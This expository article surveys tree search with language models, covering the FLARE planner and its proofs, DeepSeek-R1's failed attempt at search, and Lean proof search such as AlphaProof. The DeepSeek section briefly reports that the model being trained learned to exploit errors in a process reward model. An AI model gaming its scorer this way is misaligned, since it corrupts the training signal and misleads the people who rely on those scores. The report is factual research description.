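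## Tree search with language models

A language model can propose actions in a tree search, much as AlphaZero's network does, because it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A program can also prompt it to score an unfinished answer, or to predict the result of an action in place of the simulator. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey of such methods, treats answering a question as a search over partial lines of reasoning.

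### States, actions, simulators and scores

What counts as a state or an action depends on the task:

| Task | State | Action | Source of the next state | Score of a leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer | the text so far | a token or a reasoning step | appending the text (exact) | a check of the final answer, or a trained scorer |
| Formal proof | the goals still to prove | a proof command | a proof checker (exact) | a finished proof, or a learned value |
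| Programming | the files | an edit or a tool call | a code sandbox (exact if it copies everything) | test results |
| Question about a knowledge graph | the current entity | a link to follow | the graph (exact) | a language model's judgement |
| Web task | the site and its data | a click or a form entry | a site with a reset function (exact if the reset is complete) | a check of the result, or a language model's judgement |
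| Task with no simulator | a description | a described action | the language model's own prediction (learned) | a language model's judgement |

In most rows the simulator is exact, so prediction errors don't build up along a path as they do in MuZero. The score of an unfinished leaf is learned, however, so a deeper search can still find leaves that the scorer overrates. A web planner that can only reset the site has to replay its clicks for every branch, and on a live site it may not be able to undo a purchase.

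Written text takes the least computation to simulate, because adding a token is deterministic and saving a state means keeping a copy. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ sequences of just three tokens, so planners use larger actions. *DeepSearch* (2025), which runs tree search while training a model, adds 256 tokens at a time, so an answer of 16,384 tokens is at most 64 steps deep. *DeepSearch* compared blocks of 128 to 1,024 tokens and found that long blocks made the tree narrower and correct solutions harder to find.

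Some programs mix exact and learned scores. *IneqAgent* (2026) proves inequalities in Lean, a formal language whose compiler checks every step of a proof. Half of a leaf's score comes from Lean's checks and features of the proof text, and half from a language model that compares the remaining goals with the previous ones. These scores only guide the search, and Lean alone checks whether a proof is correct.

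### Step-by-step choice in a known graph

To study the choice of actions alone, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, used a simulator in which every move had one known result. Their main task is answering questions from a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which named links connect people, places and things. To find the country where a film's director was born, for example, a program follows links from the film to the director, the birthplace and the country. For each question, the researchers supplied a part of the graph guaranteed to contain a path to the right answer.

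The experiments compared several ways of choosing the next link, using the same language models. The single-step method takes the link with the best immediate score. Beam search keeps the eight partial paths with the best total so far. The lookahead method adds to each link's score the score of the best link that could follow it, which makes it an exhaustive search with d = 2 and leaf values of 0. As questions needed longer paths, the single-step method lost accuracy quickly. Beam search helped little, and lookahead lost accuracy more slowly.

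The table also includes FLARE, the researchers' own planner. Accuracy is an average over four language models and two existing question-answering programs, and the last three columns are averages over the three question sets.

| Method | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA | Takes a trap first | First error at step | Recovers after an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
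| Beam search | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Lookahead, d = 2 | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

A trap is a first link that has one of the best immediate scores but leads away from the answer or to a much longer path. Traps score well by definition, so a method that follows immediate scores is likely to choose them, and the 55.6 per cent is less surprising than it looks. It is more informative that the methods did equally well when forced to start with a correct link and all failed when forced to start with a trap.

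### What the propositions prove

Wang and colleagues also prove that choosing actions one step at a time can fail badly when the choice depends only on a step-wise score. This score is a number for each state and action, and it need not reflect what happens later.

Suppose the score ranks action a above action b. We can construct a problem in which a leads to no reward, while b leads to a state where the next step gives a reward of M. A policy that follows the score takes a and gets 0. Since M can be arbitrarily large, the loss is unbounded.

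Beam search has the same weakness at any width B. If one good action scores 0 and B + 1 useless actions score 1, the beam keeps B of the useless actions and drops the good one before the search reaches its reward.

A planner that simulates one step beyond each action solves both problems because it finds the M. Wang and colleagues call this one-step lookahead, but the planner adds up two rewards, so the search horizon is d = 2.

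The proofs are sound, but their result is narrower than the paper's title. The chooser fails because its score contains no information about the future. Acting greedily on the optimal action values Q\*, which do contain that information, is optimal without any search. Whether a language model needs search therefore depends on how close its scores come to Q\*, which depends on its training.

A further proposition limits what lookahead itself can promise. For a planner that scores unfinished leaves at 0, there are problems in which the loss is at least

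$$R_{max}\left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{d+1} \right\rfloor$$

In the proof, the choice between two doors recurs every d + 1 steps. Each time, the better door gives a reward of $R_{max}$ one step beyond the search horizon, and the tie rule picks the other door. With H = 13, the loss is at least 6 $R_{max}$ for d = 1, 3 $R_{max}$ for d = 3 and $R_{max}$ for d = 11.

### FLARE

FLARE (Future-aware LookAhead with Reward Estimation) runs a Monte Carlo tree search before each real move, with 16 simulations of at most three steps and a selection rule much like UCT's. At each new state, a language model proposes up to eight actions, and the search considers only those. The model also scores each simulated path as a whole by comparing it with other simulated paths. If a path closely resembles one of up to 200 stored paths, the program reuses the stored score.

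FLARE then plays the first action with the highest average score and searches again at the next state. The model's evaluation of an unfinished path serves as a leaf estimate, so the proposition about leaves valued at 0 doesn't apply directly. Three steps also cover most of the path in these data sets, where questions typically need one to four links.

FLARE had the best accuracy in every combination of question set, language model and program. FLARE with Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, beat GPT-4o choosing step by step in five of six comparisons and lost the sixth by 0.1 points. Lookahead with d = 2 was less dependable, and beam search beat it on GrailQA with all four models in one of the two programs.

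Wang and colleagues credit FLARE's gains to simulating the future and passing the outcomes back to earlier choices, but the d = 2 baseline does both to a limited extent. FLARE also looks one step further, uses more computation and judges whole paths instead of adding up step scores, and the experiments don't separate the effects of these differences.

FLARE's limit of eight actions and its stored scores both saved tokens. With the smallest model, FLARE answered 74.9 per cent of questions correctly using 21,000 tokens. To do about as well, it needed 61,000 tokens without the limit and 34,000 without stored scores. With more tokens, FLARE kept improving, while beam search and lookahead soon levelled off and the single-step method hardly improved. FLARE's remaining failures came more often from looping or stopping too early than from bad first moves.

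Earlier tree searches with language models scored lower than FLARE on CWQ. Tree of Thoughts reached 64.3 per cent, Reasoning via Planning, in which the language model predicts the next state itself, reached 68.2, and Language Agent Tree Search reached 70.3. FLARE with GPT-4o reached 73.6 and 78.8 in its two programs, and the strongest specialised method, at 75.8, beat only the first. Some of these figures come from earlier papers, whose programs may not have had a graph guaranteed to contain the answer.

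A second test used ALFWorld, a text version of household chores in which some plausible actions make the task impossible to finish. On 200 tasks with GPT-4o mini, an agent that reasons and acts one step at a time succeeded on 61.3 per cent, and adding beam search raised this to 66.7. Tree search that carried out its whole plan reached 73.5, and FLARE, which replans after every move, reached 77.8. That is good evidence for replanning when scores are unreliable. But a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which writes out its reasoning and runs no search, reached 77.4, a difference from FLARE of less than one task in 200.

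All the language models in the graph tests date from 2024 and answer without the long written reasoning of later systems. The single-step baseline is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would choose actions if it first wrote thousands of tokens about their consequences.

### DeepSeek's attempt at tree search

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a failed attempt to apply the AlphaZero loop to a language model. DeepSeek prompted the model to divide its answers into marked reasoning steps and used a trained value model to guide a Monte Carlo tree search over the steps. The company then trained both models on the answers the search found and repeated the cycle.

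The first obstacle was the number of possible continuations. The developers limited how far the search could extend each node, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The second obstacle was training the value model, which guides every step of the search. It was very hard to train it to judge small differences between partial answers, so the cycle didn't produce steady improvement. The developers add that search with a trained value model can still improve answers at test time, and that their failure doesn't show the approach can't work.

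They had similar trouble with process reward models, which score each reasoning step. It was hard to define a step, and harder to tell whether an intermediate step was right. The model being trained also learned to exploit the scorer's errors.

The method that worked does not score partial answers. For each question, the model writes 16 complete answers, and simple rules reward a correct final result and the right format. During training, accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7 per cent, with about 16 times as much computation. The answers also grew longer, and within each one the model increasingly tried alternatives and went back to check earlier steps. This is a kind of search, but all the branches are in one text, and the model itself chooses which to follow.

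### Training a model to search on its own

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can learn to search a tree from a final reward alone. Their agent is a very small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. It starts at the root of a hidden tree in which every node has either k children or none, and one leaf is the goal. At each step it moves to a child or the parent, and observes only the current node and whether that node is an ordinary node, a wrong leaf or the goal. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Repeating an action at the same node ends the episode.

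The network solves the task by depth-first search, which follows a branch to its end, backs up, and tries the next one. This requires two attention heads, parts of the network that look up information earlier in the record of moves. One head finds the actions already tried at the current node, and the other detects a failed leaf and triggers a move up. Yang and colleagues prove that training on trees one level deep, and then two levels deep, produces both heads. The trained agent also succeeds on deeper trees.

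When some branches are more likely to contain the goal, an agent trained with discounting learns to try them first. Suppose a one-level tree has two leaves, and the goal is behind the first with probability 0.7. Trying that leaf first takes 1.6 moves on average, because a wrong choice adds a move up and another down, while trying the other leaf first takes 2.4.

This agent searches by making real moves, so it needs moves it can undo. In the six-position walk, an agent that explored left would enter position 0 and end the episode with a reward of 3, so depth-first search through real moves can't replace lookahead there. A model that writes out its options before it moves doesn't have this limitation.

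Kim, Doo and Seo (2026), in *TSLM*, train a language model on complete search trees, including the failed branches, with special tokens that mark where a branch starts. The model then explores several branches within one generation. This avoids the repeated computation of external tree search, which runs the model separately for each branch and often processes the shared beginning again.

### Explicit search at equal cost

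Whether external search beats longer reasoning or repeated sampling depends on the compute budget, and many comparisons don't hold it fixed, so *When LLM Meets Tree Search* calls for a standard way of reporting compute. According to *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025), repeated sampling is simple and suits tasks whose answers are easy to check, but it wastes computation, while tree search suits complex planning but is harder to build.

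More search doesn't always help language models, just as it didn't always help Atari agents. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) compared tree-search methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at growing token budgets. According to the paper, accuracy should rise with the budget, but existing AlphaZero-style search doesn't ensure this. Its remedy includes sequential halving, which divides each round's simulations equally among the candidates, drops the worse half and repeats. This leaves more simulations for comparing candidates that are close in quality. With eight candidates and 96 simulations, there are three rounds of 32, so each remaining candidate gets 4 simulations in the first round, 8 in the second and 16 in the third.

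Much of the wasted computation in tree search with language models comes from branches that have the same meaning. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) finds that this is often true of continuations of the same partial answer in mathematics, general-knowledge questions and planning. A table of repeated states can't detect these duplicates, because differently worded texts count as different states. The paper proposes expanding a step more when its outcome is uncertain and less when it is nearly settled.

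Not all results favour simple sampling. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) cites REBASE, a tree search guided by a step scorer, which beat both sampling and ordinary Monte Carlo tree search. The review also notes that methods which refine an answer in sequence avoid some repetition but use more compute per sample and can compound their errors. Together, these studies suggest that the quality of the scorer and how the program divides its budget matter more than whether it builds a tree.

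### Proof search

Formal proof avoids the problem that defeated DeepSeek, because a checker can determine exactly when a proof is complete. Overestimating a leaf's value wastes time but can't produce a false proof. A prover also runs a single search for each theorem and, unlike a chess program, never has to play a move before it has found a complete solution, as *NanoProof* (2026) points out.

DeepMind's AlphaProof uses tree search to find proofs, with Lean as its simulator (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). A state is the list of facts and goals at one point in a proof, and an action is a tactic, a short command that changes them. Lean executes each tactic exactly, and the program can save and restore any state. A network with 3 billion parameters proposes tactics. Because each tactic earns a reward of −1, the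 network also estimates how many more are needed.

When a tactic splits a goal into parts, the prover has to finish all of them. AlphaProof sets the value of the split to the return of its hardest part instead of the sum. If the parts need three and seven more tactics, the value is −7, while two parts that need five each would give −5. This steers the search toward even splits.

AlphaProof's solve rates rose with its budget, given here in time on one of Google's TPU chips:

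| Budget per problem | miniF2F (school competitions) | Past Olympiad problems, without geometry | Putnam (university competition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Search and further training, 50 days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Search and further training, 500 days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Multiplying the search time by 360 added about 11 points on the two harder sets. For the last two rows, the program generated variants of each problem and trained on them before searching again, which added about 15 more points at the largest budget. The main training also reduced the need for search. The final network solved about 30 per cent of the Olympiad problems with 300 simulations, while earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with far more simulations. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof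 solved three of the five non-geometry problems after days of computation. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored 28 of 42 points, a silver medal.

Smaller teams can now run such a search. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Reap*, built a prover whose search runs inside Lean, with a network of 1.7 billion parameters. A proof state has no fixed list of tactics, so the program samples new ones gradually. It asks the network for more tactics at state s only while

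$$M(s) \le C\,N(s)^{\alpha}$$

where N(s) counts visits and M(s) counts earlier requests. With C = 1 and α = 0.5, a state with 100 visits would have had about ten requests.

With 32 attempts per problem and 8,192 simulations per attempt, the program solved 79.9 per cent of miniF2F's 244 problems. The test took about three hours on 32 graphics processors. A model of the same size that writes whole proofs without a tree solved 76.6 per cent. Larger whole-proof models with 4 and 8 billion parameters solved 86.1 and 84.6 per cent, also with 32 attempts, but an attempt with thousands of simulations takes a different amount of computation from writing one proof. As training went on, the Reap network needed fewer tactics per proof, and each tactic did more, including some of the search.

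Tree search over Lean proofs has also contributed to new mathematics. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a prover from the company Harmonic that uses one language model to propose tactics and estimate values. In January 2026 the prover produced a Lean proof of Erdős Problem 728, working from an argument that involved GPT-5.2 Pro. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls this the first recognised case of an AI system solving one of Paul Erdős's problems on its own, with no earlier solution found.

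*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, in which language models draft proofs and call AlphaProof to fill the gaps. The system solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, two of them 56 years old, for a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

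The researchers then tried a much simpler program on the nine Erdős problems, in which a language model writes a proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. Without tree search or AlphaProof, it solved all nine, though at a higher cost on the hardest. The test covered only problems that the full system had already solved, so it can't show how many others either program would solve.

Newer general models did better than AlphaProof Nexus on the same OEIS conjectures. *OEIS Open* (2026) gave each model one run per conjecture with a $50 limit, which it describes as similar to the cost of AlphaProof Nexus. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30 per cent, GPT-5.5 26 per cent and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22 per cent, against 9 per cent for AlphaProof Nexus. Because AlphaProof Nexus used a different language model (Gemini 3.1 Pro), the gap doesn't measure the value of tree search, but it does show that a stronger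 model with a proof checker can outperform a weaker one that also has a specialised search.
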